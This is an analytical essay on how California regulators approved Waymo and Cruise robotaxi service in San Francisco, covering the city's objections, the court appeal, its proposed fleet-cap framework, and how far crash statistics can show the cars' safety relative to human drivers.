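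Supporters' most ambitious argument was that robotaxis would reduce the crashes that impaired and reckless drivers cause. If that is right, each mile driven by a robotaxi instead of a person prevents a little harm, and a regulator who waits for perfect evidence lets the harm continue. Waymo made this argument when it complained that each day of delay in the summer of 2023 affected road safety.

The argument holds only if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Commissioner John Reynolds had conceded that nobody yet had the data to judge this. The argument also depends on robotaxi trips replacing car trips, because a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds a car to the road.

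The argument that delay would lead to more deaths had another problem. Both companies were already giving free driverless rides, so postponing the vote did not take any cars off the street. Delay could hardly lead to more deaths if the vote was only about fares, as Cruise told the commissioners. It could do so only if fares would pay for many more cars, in which case the vote was about the size of the fleet, as the city maintained. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, seemed to see the vote as about more than fares. In a statement quoted in KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations* after the vote, she called the permit "the true beginning of our commercial operations in San Francisco".

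The argument about access relied less on statistics. Blind people cannot drive, and a driverless car offers them a private trip at any hour. In June 2024, the leaders of 18 disability organizations wrote to the Commission in united support of wider Waymo service. In their letter, *Joint Comments in Support of Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), they put the number of Californians with a disability at 4 million. Other people saw advantages that the Commission's rules hardly mention. Quartz reported that one resident at the August 2023 meeting liked the Chinese-language service in Waymo's app because his mother could order a car without worrying about her English.

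The case for access is strong for some disabled riders, but for others it depends on the vehicle. A blind person can use an ordinary car, but someone in a heavy power wheelchair may need a ramp, which is why Disability Rights California protested Cruise's first permit. A stop in the traffic lane is also worst for passengers who need to get out at the curb. San Francisco's disability office joined the city's protests against both requests.

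The companies also denied that approval would leave them unsupervised. Waymo pointed out that it answered to the Commission, the DMV and NHTSA, and said that cities could use their ordinary traffic powers against any car that broke the rules. Cruise added that it had already done what its critics asked by starting with a small service at night. Waymo (2024) repeated the point about its three regulators in a statement to San Francisco's transport authority the following year. It also described a study in which it reconstructed hundreds of crashes involving vulnerable road users. According to Waymo, many such crashes are never reported to the police or an insurer, so official records make human drivers look safer around these people than they are.

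### The argument in 2026

Supporters kept writing in as Waymo asked to expand. Its 2024 request drew 81 supportive responses and five protests. The next request, for San José and more of the Peninsula, drew 23 supportive responses and no protests, according to the CPUC (2025). In January 2026 Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in further parts of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, and two bodies from San Diego protested.

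Waymo's allies had changed since 2023, but their arguments were mostly the same. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the California Bicycle Coalition, the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition and Homeboy Industries alongside the chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Street Racing Kills, a campaign against illegal racing, joined them in May. Supporters again wrote about fewer collisions and less drunk or reckless driving, and many described Waymo's work with local communities. Waymo's updated safety plan included a way for riders who have trouble finding their car to sound its horn from a distance.

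The protests came from San Diego's transit agency, which also regulates taxis, and from its taxi committee. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. It said stalled cars had blocked transit in San Francisco during the December 2025 power outage. Both bodies expected taxi drivers to lose work, and the agency wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether robotaxis could operate there. Waymo replied that neither had found fault with its application or its safety plan. It also said the Commission had refused in 2020 to give cities a veto that would produce a "patchwork" of local rules.

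That is a good argument against a local veto. Waymo's first paid driverless area covered parts of both San Francisco and San Mateo County, and a service that needed separate permission from every town on a route would be difficult to run. The argument is much weaker against conditions that the state itself sets for a particular place. Cruise's 2022 permit kept its paid cars out of the busiest part of San Francisco and off the streets in the daytime without creating a patchwork of local rules.

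Staff approved the expansion on August 14, 2026, for almost the same reasons the commissioners had given three years earlier. Staff ruled that taxi competition and local control were policy questions, that the cars' ability to operate safely was a matter for the DMV, and that anyone who wanted different rules should take part in the Commission's current rulemaking on robotaxis.

### The appeal over Waymo's permit

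Before going to court, San Francisco applied to the CPUC on September 11, 2023, for rehearings of both approvals, according to the agency. An applicant for rehearing must show that the CPUC made a legal error and may not ask it to reweigh the evidence. On November 8, the CPUC rewrote the passages on environmental review in the Waymo resolution and otherwise left the approval in place.

The city then petitioned the California Court of Appeal to review the Waymo decision. At the hearing in November 2024, its lawyers argued that the Commission had abused its discretion by letting Waymo operate without imposing requirements, even though the cars posed serious safety hazards. *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval* (Atkins, 2024) quotes them as saying, "There are no guardrails."

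Abuse of discretion is hard to prove. Judges ask whether the agency stayed within its legal powers, followed the rules that bound it and had a reasonable basis for its decision. A permit decision can pass that test even if the judges, or many other sensible people, would have made a different one.

On January 14, 2025, three justices ruled for the Commission in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*, whose official citation is 108 Cal.App.5th 22. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that they held that Waymo's application satisfied the Deployment Decision and found no basis for concluding that the Commission had exceeded its authority. They also cited evidence of Waymo's good safety record. They rejected the city's crash rate, much as the Commission had, because the city had extrapolated it from limited data without allowing for differences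 such as rural driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025).

The ruling confirms that the Commission may approve a company that meets its existing requirements, even if a city objects. It does not establish that those requirements are strict enough, or that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The environmental claims were before the California Supreme Court instead, because state law requires such claims against the Commission to be heard there. They were still pending in October 2024.

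The CPUC lists Cruise's approval as "Currently stayed" under a November 2023 decision, meaning the Commission suspended its effect without canceling it. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, so Cruise could not have used the approval anyway. The city's petition concerned Waymo, and the 2025 ruling did not decide whether the Commission was right to approve Cruise on the same reasoning, given Cruise's different record.

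### What neither agency weighed

In 2023, the DMV and the Commission together did not cover everything that matters about a robotaxi service, which weakens the Commission's argument. The DMV considered whether the vehicles were safe to operate on public roads, and the Commission considered whether the company had a reasonable plan for its passengers. Neither had to decide how much delay to other people was acceptable or how many robotaxis San Francisco's streets could handle.

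A car that stops when its software cannot handle a situation may be doing what its designers intended, and stopping may be the safest choice for its passenger. But if it stops on a streetcar line, it also delays everyone on the streetcar. The DMV required a plan telling police and fire crews how to deal with a driverless car, but such a plan does not limit how often the cars get in the way. The number of stalled cars also matters, because a street that copes with one an hour may jam with ten, even if all ten drive equally well. Neither review covered lost taxi work or lost bus passengers either.

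According to the CPUC, Cruise answered its critics in 2023 by saying that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV, traffic enforcement was a matter for the city, and effects on transit and traffic were outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Each claim is defensible by itself, but together they leave the city to write tickets after a street has been blocked and make nobody responsible for considering beforehand how many blockages a larger service would cause.

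The law probably did not force this result. The Passenger Charter-party Carriers Act names "carrier and public safety" among its purposes, and in 2023 the Commission described its safety mandate as broad. When Los Angeles relied on that mandate a year later, the Commission treated the Act's safety language as a preamble, which it could satisfy through specific duties such as handling complaints promptly and acting against illegal carriers. This narrower reading helped the Commission defend the approvals, but it also left less reason to trust the Commission with whatever the DMV did not examine.

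Defenders of the approvals can fairly answer that a permit does not end regulation, since both agencies can suspend a company or change the terms of its permit. The agencies have also since begun to ask some of the missing questions. The DMV's 2026 rules require a company to state its expected fleet size and to report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes. In May 2026 Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions, and waited for the answer before approving the expansion. In its new rulemaking the Commission has asked how stopped cars affected police and fire services during the December 2025 outage, and the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) addresses that question. San Francisco had wanted this kind of information before the 2023 vote.

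## The case for slower expansion and a say for the city

In 2022 San Francisco's agencies welcomed Cruise's small night service, and in 2023 they asked the Commission to let paid service grow in steps, with each step depending on how the cars had performed. They did not ask it to keep driverless taxis off the city's streets. Two agencies led the case. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) manages the streets and runs the Muni buses and trains. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) plans and funds transport, and the city's supervisors sit as its board. The fire department supplied much of the evidence, and the police department joined some of the filings.

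### Why a larger fleet is a different risk

In comments on Cruise's first permit, San Francisco (2022) approved of starting late at night, when Cruise's remaining faults would endanger fewer people and transit was scarce. But the city warned that the permit would not stop Cruise from adding cars, and that Commission staff could on their own later approve rush-hour service downtown.

The case for slower expansion starts with the fact that a larger fleet causes more stalls, even if each car is as reliable as before. Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day and stalls in traffic once every 1,000 miles. With 30 cars, the city would have to deal with about three stalls a day. With 400, it would have to deal with about 40, or one every 36 minutes.

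Each stall also does more harm on a busy street. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) describes an evening in September 2022 when five stopped Cruise cars blocked a bus on Mission Street for at least 13 minutes and held up 45 riders. The agency estimated that the same blockage would have held up about 100 riders in the daytime, and that a rush-hour delay could have affected roughly 6,000 people along the lines. The last figure is crude, since the rush-hour estimates for this incident and two others come to about a tenth of the lines' daily ridership. It shows how many people a delay might reach, not how many would arrive late. But delays do spread through a transit system. The city says one 15-minute delay in the Market Street subway can cause a total of 10 train-hours of delay.

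Robotaxis can also fail together. San Francisco (2023) pointed out in its comments on the draft approval that Cruise's cars generally ran the same driving software, so a weakness in one was probably in all of them. Hundreds of human drivers rarely make the same mistake on the same evening. Of the stoppages that people reported to the city in 2022, 15 percent involved several Cruise cars stopped in a cluster.

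Of the 231 incidents with Cruise cars reported in the city's log, 81 percent happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., and only 12 percent during the morning and evening peaks. San Francisco admitted that it could not tell whether the cars drove worse in the dark or drove more at night, but it treated the pattern as a reason for caution before they expanded into peak hours. Without mileage for each hour, the log can't show whether rush-hour driving was harder for the cars, so the case for keeping them off the streets at those times depends on how much harm a stalled car does then.

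San Francisco also had the precedent of Uber and Lyft in mind. In 2013 the Commission let them grow and planned to set requirements later if needed. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the two companies caused half of the growth in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016. The city also blamed Uber and Lyft for a decline in wheelchair-accessible taxis. It had once issued 100 permits for such taxis, but by 2022 only 21 were in active service. If a regulator waits until it has measured effects like these, the company will already have customers and investors who will resist any limit.

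The unions that opposed the 2023 approvals worried mainly about drivers' jobs. A safety permit is a poor tool for protecting jobs, because safe robotaxis displace drivers as much as dangerous ones do. A better argument for the unions, based on the history of accessible taxis, is that if robotaxis that cannot carry a heavy wheelchair take the taxis' ordinary customers, the drivers who do carry wheelchairs may go out of business too.

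### What the city proposed

The city protested both companies' requests in January 2023. Its protest against Cruise sets out the plan in most detail:

- Companies would report their driverless miles every month, along with the place and length of every unplanned stop in a traffic lane. For each pickup, they would report how far from the curb the car stopped and for how long.
- They would make these reports public, and everyone would have at least 30 days to study them before the Commission approved an expansion.
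- Paid driverless cars would stay out of the downtown core and off the streets in the weekday peaks (7 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 7 p.m.) until the company had shown, over at least several months, that it could operate there without significantly disrupting traffic and transit.
- Fleets would grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and then 400 cars.
- The Commission would promptly hold workshops on data and disability access. If it thought it could not require the new data as a permit condition, it would hold them before approving Cruise's request.

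The city called the first group of figures readiness measures and kept them separate from effects such as congestion and empty driving, which it thought regulators could reasonably watch over time. Anyone could use the reports to work out how many stops a company had per mile and how many minutes those stops blocked lanes. In the Deployment Decision, the Commission had already planned to hold such a workshop within a year.

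The plan called for "low rates" of unplanned stops but set no threshold, so a company could not know in advance what would satisfy the city. It also limited only paid service, so companies could still have run free driverless rides downtown at rush hour. The plan would have worked by making growth there unprofitable, although the city presented it as a way to keep hazards off the busiest streets.

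Others made similar requests. The California Transit Association wanted limits on area, hours and fleet size, as well as reports on blocked lanes. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) wanted uniform performance standards that Cruise would have to meet before it expanded.

The Commission rejected all of this. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) states that the Deployment Decision "does not prescribe or contemplate a particular progression" for testing and deployment. That is accurate, but the decision does not forbid a progression either. The city could also point out that the Commission had begun with a small service in 2022 and had written then that Cruise's safety procedures might not be enough for a larger one. But that precedent was weaker than it looks, because Cruise had proposed the night hours and the 30 cars itself,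 and the Commission had never imposed such limits on a company that objected.

The commissioners also relied on the DMV's approval of both companies to drive throughout the city at all hours. San Francisco replied that this approval "sets a ceiling" on what the Commission may allow, not a minimum it must allow. The city had the stronger argument, because the DMV's decision about where the cars could drive did not oblige the Commission to let a company sell rides in all of those places from the first day.

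### The rehearing applications

In September 2023 the city applied for rehearings of both approvals. In the application on Waymo, San Francisco (2023) argued that the Commission had evidence of serious hazards but imposed no condition to measure or reduce them. The commissioners had called unplanned stops and intrusions on emergency scenes hazardous, but they did not require Waymo to avoid, limit or count such incidents.

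The Commission had already dismissed the city's reports as "anecdotes" in the August resolutions. San Francisco said it had to rely on chance reports from the public and its own staff because the Commission did not make the companies keep a record. Commissioner Shiroma had sided with the city on this point before voting against the approvals. She called the finding that both companies had a good safety record "short-sighted".

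The Commission needed more evidence to refuse a permit than to require data. Several hundred scattered reports cannot show how often a car stalls per mile, so they were a weak basis for refusing a permit. But they were more than enough to show that stalls happened and sometimes obstructed fire crews, which is all a regulator needs to make a company count them. The Commission's reply is therefore a valid objection to the city's limits on hours and fleets, but not to its request for data.

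The evidence against Waymo was also weaker than the evidence against Cruise. Most of the stoppages reported in 2022 involved Cruise cars, and the city conceded that it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less. The Commission's draft approval for Waymo did not mention trouble with emergency crews. By May 2023, SFMTA was arguing that Waymo's record that year no longer justified the omission.

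San Francisco also objected to using an advice letter for such a disputed request, as Los Angeles would in 2024. The city said the Commission had failed to formally use what fire officials told it on August 7, three days before the vote, and cited a 2011 case in which the Commission threw out its own approval of a power line in Ventura County partly because it had not dealt with the fire risk. The comparison is fair, although the Deployment Decision had prescribed the advice letter for driverless permits.

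At the August vote, Commissioner Darcie Houck asked staff to report back in three months with options for capping the fleets or suspending the programs if the cars got in the way more often. The city replied that such steps should come before an unlimited approval. Houck's request also implied that the Commission had the power to cap fleets and could have used it in August. That is hard to reconcile with the resolution she voted for, in which the Commission set no limit on fleet size on the grounds that the DMV has authority over the vehicles.

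Instead of imposing conditions, the commissioners relied on the companies to cooperate with local officials. San Francisco had reason to doubt this would be enough. Cruise had met with city staff about incidents involving police and fire crews but had declined to discuss in detail the incidents that blocked transit.

The city's last argument concerned environmental review. In 2021, the Commission had called the effects of creating a set of rules "far too speculative." San Francisco argued that the effects were much easier to predict in 2023, when the Commission was approving a particular company with a long waiting list. The city expected many of the new trips to replace bus rides and walks, as it said ride-hailing trips had.

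Neither the application nor the later appeal overturned Waymo's approval. The city did eventually get most of what it wanted on data. In November 2024 the Commission adopted new reporting rules that cover stopped vehicles, and they took effect in January 2025, seventeen months after the approval vote. According to SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025), the companies then asked for confidentiality, and the public received heavily redacted reports.

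### Who should control the streets

Besides better conditions from the state, LADOT wanted cities to have permitting authority and companies to share live data through the Mobility Data Specification, a common format that lets a city see how vehicles use its streets and curbs.

The Commission refused to share its authority, saying it had settled the question in 2020 when it declined to adopt a "sandbox" approach, a trial under special conditions that is usually small and closely supervised. LADOT was probably asking the wrong body, because an agency that holds a power by statute cannot easily hand it to hundreds of cities, but the legislature can.

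The Commission also told cities that they could enforce the traffic laws themselves, but for moving violations they mostly could not. A California traffic ticket is a notice to appear in court, which the driver signs before the officer lets them go, and a driverless car has nobody to sign it. San Francisco had assumed that police could ticket driverless cars for moving violations until April 2022, when officers stopped a Cruise car driving without headlights. Officers could ticket a robotaxi for illegal parking, and a red-light camera could catch one. But if an officer saw one run a red light, Cruise owed nothing, while a human driver would have owed $490 and received a point on their license.

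Two bills in the state legislature addressed these complaints in 2024. SB 915, by Senator Dave Cortese of San José, would have let cities regulate robotaxis by ordinance, including by requiring a city permit, capping the number of vehicles and restricting their hours. It passed the Senate but died in the Assembly. AB 1777, by Assemblymember Phil Ting of San Francisco, became law. It created the notices of noncompliance that police can now send to manufacturers in response to bad driving, but it gave cities no say in whether the service operates.

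Waymo's objection to a patchwork of local rules applies to a bill like SB 915, because local caps and hours could be hard to apply to trips between cities. A car that takes someone from San Francisco to Daly City and picks up its next passenger there might count against both cities' caps. If one city closed its streets to robotaxis at 7 a.m., the car might have no legal way back. Cities have long licensed taxis, but a taxi driver can learn where the permit applies and go home at the end of a shift, while a robotaxi company plans its whole fleet around one service area.

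San Francisco's own proposals of 2023 avoided this problem, because they left every decision with the Commission.

### The city's position in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the supervisors who sit as SFCTA's board voted nine to none, with two members absent, to approve a permit framework that fills the first gap in the 2023 plan. The framework is a concept with no legal force. Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, two academic critics of the industry's safety claims, advised on it. A company would pass through five stages, and the cap on its fleet would depend on the area's population. The table shows what the caps would be in a city of about 830,000 people, roughly the size of San Francisco.

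| Stage | Cars per company | Hours | Area | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 330 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 165 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph |
| Driverless, paid, first step | 330 | Evening | Mainly low-density residential | 25 mph |
| Driverless, paid, second step | 1,660 | Midday and evening | Outside the urban core | 35 mph |
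| Driverless, paid, third step | 3,300 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph |

The framework also sets numerical limits that account for fleet size. In the driverless pilot, a company's cars could obstruct emergency crews about once every 14,000 miles. By the last stage, the limit is once every 500,000 miles. SFCTA equates these limits with about one incident a week, so as a fleet grows, each car has to obstruct crews less often for the company to keep its permit. A regulator could send a company back a stage for missing the standards, or excuse the company if another driver was plainly at fault.

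The crash standards are less useful. SFCTA provisionally set the limit at the national average for human drivers, 75 injuries per 100 million miles, but a company could start charging fares after 1 million driverless miles. Human drivers would average 0.75 injuries over that distance, so a record with no injuries would be very weak evidence of safety. SFCTA accepts this. It describes the framework as a way to limit the public's exposure while the evidence comes in, and says that proving the cars safe is a separate task.

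The fleet caps are generous. Two companies at the last stage could together run about 6,600 cars, more than the 6,000 that Uber and Lyft combined had on San Francisco's streets at their busiest in 2016. Cruise and Waymo each had around 300 cars or fewer in 2023, so the framework would have slowed them mainly by keeping them out of downtown and off the streets during the day. Because the caps depend on population, the state could apply the same rules in every city, which would mostly avoid a patchwork of local rules.

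SFMTA's requests in 2026 are narrower. In February SFMTA answered the Commission's questions about the December 2025 power outage, together with the fire, police and emergency management departments. It asked the Commission and the DMV to make each company:

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and update it as the fleet or service area grows;
- consult the affected public agencies on the draft;
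- give local authorities the number, length and location of its cars' stoppages when they ask;
- test the plan in exercises with those agencies.

In the filing, the agency keeps the central idea of 2023, that a company's duties should grow with its fleet, but does not ask for a cap on Waymo's fleet or a ban on downtown or rush-hour service. It wants companies to be required to cooperate with local emergency planners, and notes that in its experience companies cooperate best with a city while a permit decision is pending. An approval with no limits removes most of the incentive to cooperate.

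The state has accepted parts of the case. In June 2025, SFMTA and the police and fire departments welcomed the DMV's plan to give itself clearer power to modify a permit when a problem does not warrant suspension (SFMTA, 2025), and the rules now include that power. In other comments on the rules, SFMTA was disappointed that companies could certify their own readiness and that the DMV set no time limits for dealing with emergency crews.

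The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed in September 2026, would grant part of what the city wanted. It would make the approved area, hours and conditions public for two more of the Commission's programs, as San Francisco and Los Angeles had asked. But LADOT and SFCTA also wanted companies to complete a new 30-day period of driving before some expansions, and Baker rejected this because an established company already has experience on the road. That reasoning is more convincing for a move to a similar suburb than for LADOT's example, a first move onto freeways.

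Unions are asking for more than the city is. Locals of the Service Employees International Union want any return to service after a suspension to require approval from state and local agencies. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance proposed a moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports until the Commission has settled the main questions in its rulemaking.

San Francisco's elected leaders no longer agree on driverless taxis. The supervisors' 2025 vote left the 2023 policy largely intact, and after the outage Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called a hearing on how Waymo and the power company had performed. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who took office in January 2025, has been more welcoming, and that year he let Waymo use the part of Market Street that is closed to private cars. He has also had to step in when the city could not get an effective response from the company. According to SFMTA, he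 contacted Waymo directly during emergencies in June and December 2025, after dispatchers had spent long periods on its hotline for emergency crews.

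## What crash records can show

In 2023 San Francisco calculated that Cruise's and Waymo's cars had injury crashes more often than average drivers, while the Commission found that both companies had a good safety record. There were too few driverless miles to show which was right. Waymo's record is now long enough to support a conclusion about its safety on ordinary city streets, but Cruise published too little data for anyone to judge its safety fairly.

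### The exchange of 2023

In May 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies estimated injury crash rates for Cruise and Waymo from the companies' own reports to the DMV, the Commission and NHTSA. The estimates cover June to November 2022, the latest period for which the agencies had mileage from both the DMV and the Commission. They counted four injury crashes in 789,976 miles of self-driving by Cruise, or 506 per 100 million miles, 6.3 times the national figure of 80 injuries. For Waymo, they counted two injury crashes in 1.92 million miles, or 104 per 100 million, 1.3 times the national figure.

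The Commission objected to the Cruise estimate, much as it did to the Waymo one, because the estimate rested on too few miles, used a national baseline that ignores road type, and ignored who caused the crashes. The CPUC printed Cruise's descriptions of all four crashes. Three of the cars had a safety driver. A motorcyclist merging behind one of them touched its bumper, and an SUV hit another from behind twice at a red light. A cyclist hit the third just after its safety driver had taken over to avoid a car backing out of a parking space. The fourth car, which was driverless, stopped partway through a left turn, and a Toyota Prius doing about 40 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone went straight from a turn lane and hit it.

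These accounts favor Cruise, but Cruise wrote them, and the Commission acknowledged that they contained no finding of fault. The city noted that, according to NHTSA, many self-driving cars hit from behind seemed to have braked suddenly without good reason. A car that stops in the middle of a left turn may also have contributed to a crash, even if the other driver was speeding.

The Commission cited as evidence of safety that none of Cruise's five collisions under its driverless fare permit caused injuries and, in its Waymo resolution, that driverless Waymos had been in no injury collisions in California. San Francisco answered that Cruise had driven only 87,283 miles under that permit, so it had a collision about every 17,500 miles. At that rate, the average American, who drives 13,476 miles a year, would have almost one collision a year. This comparison was unfair to Cruise because the company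 had to report even trivial contacts that most drivers would not report.

The city was right, though, that the Commission had selected a small part of Cruise's driving, since the fare permit covered at most a tenth of it. The Commission described a record without injuries because the driverless car's collision with the Prius fell outside the permit, although the same document reported that people in both cars received medical treatment after that crash. Cruise's injury-crash rate was zero on the permit's miles, about 2.3 per million on roughly 425,000 driverless miles, and 5.1 per million on all the self-driving miles the city counted.

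### What a few crashes can establish

If a fleet drives 790,000 miles without an injury crash, that record rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only injury crash rates of about 3.8 per million miles or more. That is almost five times the national figure the city used (0.8 per million). The calculation assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. The chance of seeing none is then e^(−m), where m is the expected number of crashes, and it drops to 5 percent when m is about 3. Three crashes in 0.79 million miles is about 3.8 per million.

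Cruise's cars drove 87,283 miles under its fare permit without an injury. The same calculation for those miles rules out only injury rates above about 34 per million miles, so this record is almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

Even a few crashes can show that a fleet's rate is above average. Cruise's four injury crashes in 790,000 miles give a rate of 5.1 per million miles, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 13. That range is wide, but all of it lies above the national figure of 0.8. A fleet with a true rate of 0.8 would have four or more injury crashes over that distance only about once in 250 tries. For Cruise, the Commission's complaint about the short record was therefore weaker than it seemed, but it was valid for Waymo. Waymo's two crashes in 1.92 million miles give a range of 0.13 to 3.8, which includes the national figure, so the city could not show that Waymo was worse than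 average.

The baseline was the bigger problem. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that supported both companies' requests, also argued that national averages are misleading for San Francisco and asked for better local data on human drivers. Waymo now publishes a local benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than eight times the figure the city used. The table applies both benchmarks to the crashes the city counted.

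| Fleet, June to November 2022 | Miles | Injury crashes counted | Expected at the national figure | Expected at Waymo's San Francisco benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 790,000 | 4 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Waymo | 1.92 million | 2 | 1.5 | 12.9 |

Against the second benchmark, Cruise looks about average and Waymo much better than average. The city could still be right about Cruise, because the benchmark reflects the neighborhoods where Waymo drives, and safety drivers were in the cars for many of the miles in the table. But changing only the baseline can move a rate from 6.3 times the human rate to slightly below it.

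Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than measuring its crash rate. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US death rate has stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, average drivers would have about 0.01 deaths in 790,000 miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance doesn't show that a fleet is safer than average. A fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate was below 1.25 per 100 million. With one death, it would need about 380 million.

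Even those figures assume that the national rate applies locally. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). A robotaxi company has to drive more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers in a city where those drivers are already safer.

Minor crashes are more common than severe ones, so they provide enough data for a comparison sooner. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo judged 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events but not in severe ones. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) would track collisions that only damage property alongside injuries.

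By mid-August 2023 the city had become more cautious. In a filing to NHTSA about a vehicle General Motors wanted to build, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) said there were too few driverless miles to draw statistically significant conclusions about crash rates. It added that rates of severe and fatal crashes leave out other safety problems, such as cars that get in the way of emergency crews.

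### Cruise's comparison with human drivers

Cruise had published a much more flattering comparison that spring. It reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions and were the main cause of 92 percent fewer collisions. Its benchmark came from human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, who are a better match for a robotaxi than the average US driver.

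Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, got the opposite result. They divided reported crashes by the roughly 750,000 driverless miles Cruise reported to the Commission. Cruise had about 59 crashes per million miles in its free service and 64 in its paid one, more than any human group in the comparison, including the ride-hail drivers in Cruise's own benchmark. Waymo, with about a million driverless miles, had 14, slightly fewer than the human drivers. These counts include very minor contacts, so they are a poor measure of injuries, but they show that Cruise's favorable result depended on how it counted.

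In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information after a crash. That finding made the 92 percent figure hard to trust, since Cruise itself had decided which collisions its cars had mainly caused, but it did not change the crash counts. The Commission had relied on similar company accounts when it rejected the city's estimate.

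The crash that led to the suspension is weak evidence about Cruise's overall crash rate. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers in San Francisco are in a serious-injury crash about once every 2.6 million miles. Cruise drove almost 2.1 million driverless miles there in the first half of 2023 alone, so one such crash is compatible with ordinary human driving.

Nobody outside the company can now settle the question. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash rates can therefore be studied only for operators that publish their mileage. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can show an unusual weakness, such as a high share of crashes in turns, but not how often a fleet crashes.

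### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes its mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rates below are injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
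|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 million (whole Bay Area) | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo reports an even larger reduction in severe crashes. Three of its crashes caused a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 the benchmark predicts. It also reports seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with a predicted 93.

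Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The benchmark therefore accounts for most of the difference between, for example, the 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles and the 90 percent reduction in San Francisco. San Francisco has 30 percent of the miles but nearly 60 percent of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, so that total depends heavily on whether the city's human benchmark of 6.71 is right.

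Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then make three adjustments:

- They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's record normally counts only its own car and its own miles, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Nationally, this changes the rate of police-reported crashes from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.
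- They raise the human injury figure because, by NHTSA's estimate, drivers do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police.
- They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be denser and to have more crashes.

The city made none of these adjustments in 2023. Its method then would put Waymo's current rate in San Francisco 16 percent below the national figure instead of 90 percent below the local one. That rate would also barely meet the limit of 75 injuries per 100 million miles that SFCTA proposed in 2025, and might exceed it if Waymo's crashes often injure more than one person.

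The correction for unreported crashes is the most debatable of the three because it is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that reporting habits may differ between cities. Even without the correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74 percent.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in three peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One describes the benchmarks, and the other two compare Waymo's record with them at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. At 7.1 million miles, the researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. The second figure includes more minor crashes, which self-driving car companies report more thoroughly than human drivers do.

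### Checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo's authorship is a fair reason for suspicion, because the company chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the adjustments. But it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, and the crash reports are public, so others can redo the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied the crash reports that self-driving companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each of 736 crashes. They counted 22 percent as crashes that would have been reported, including 64 involving driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. For injury crashes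 the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

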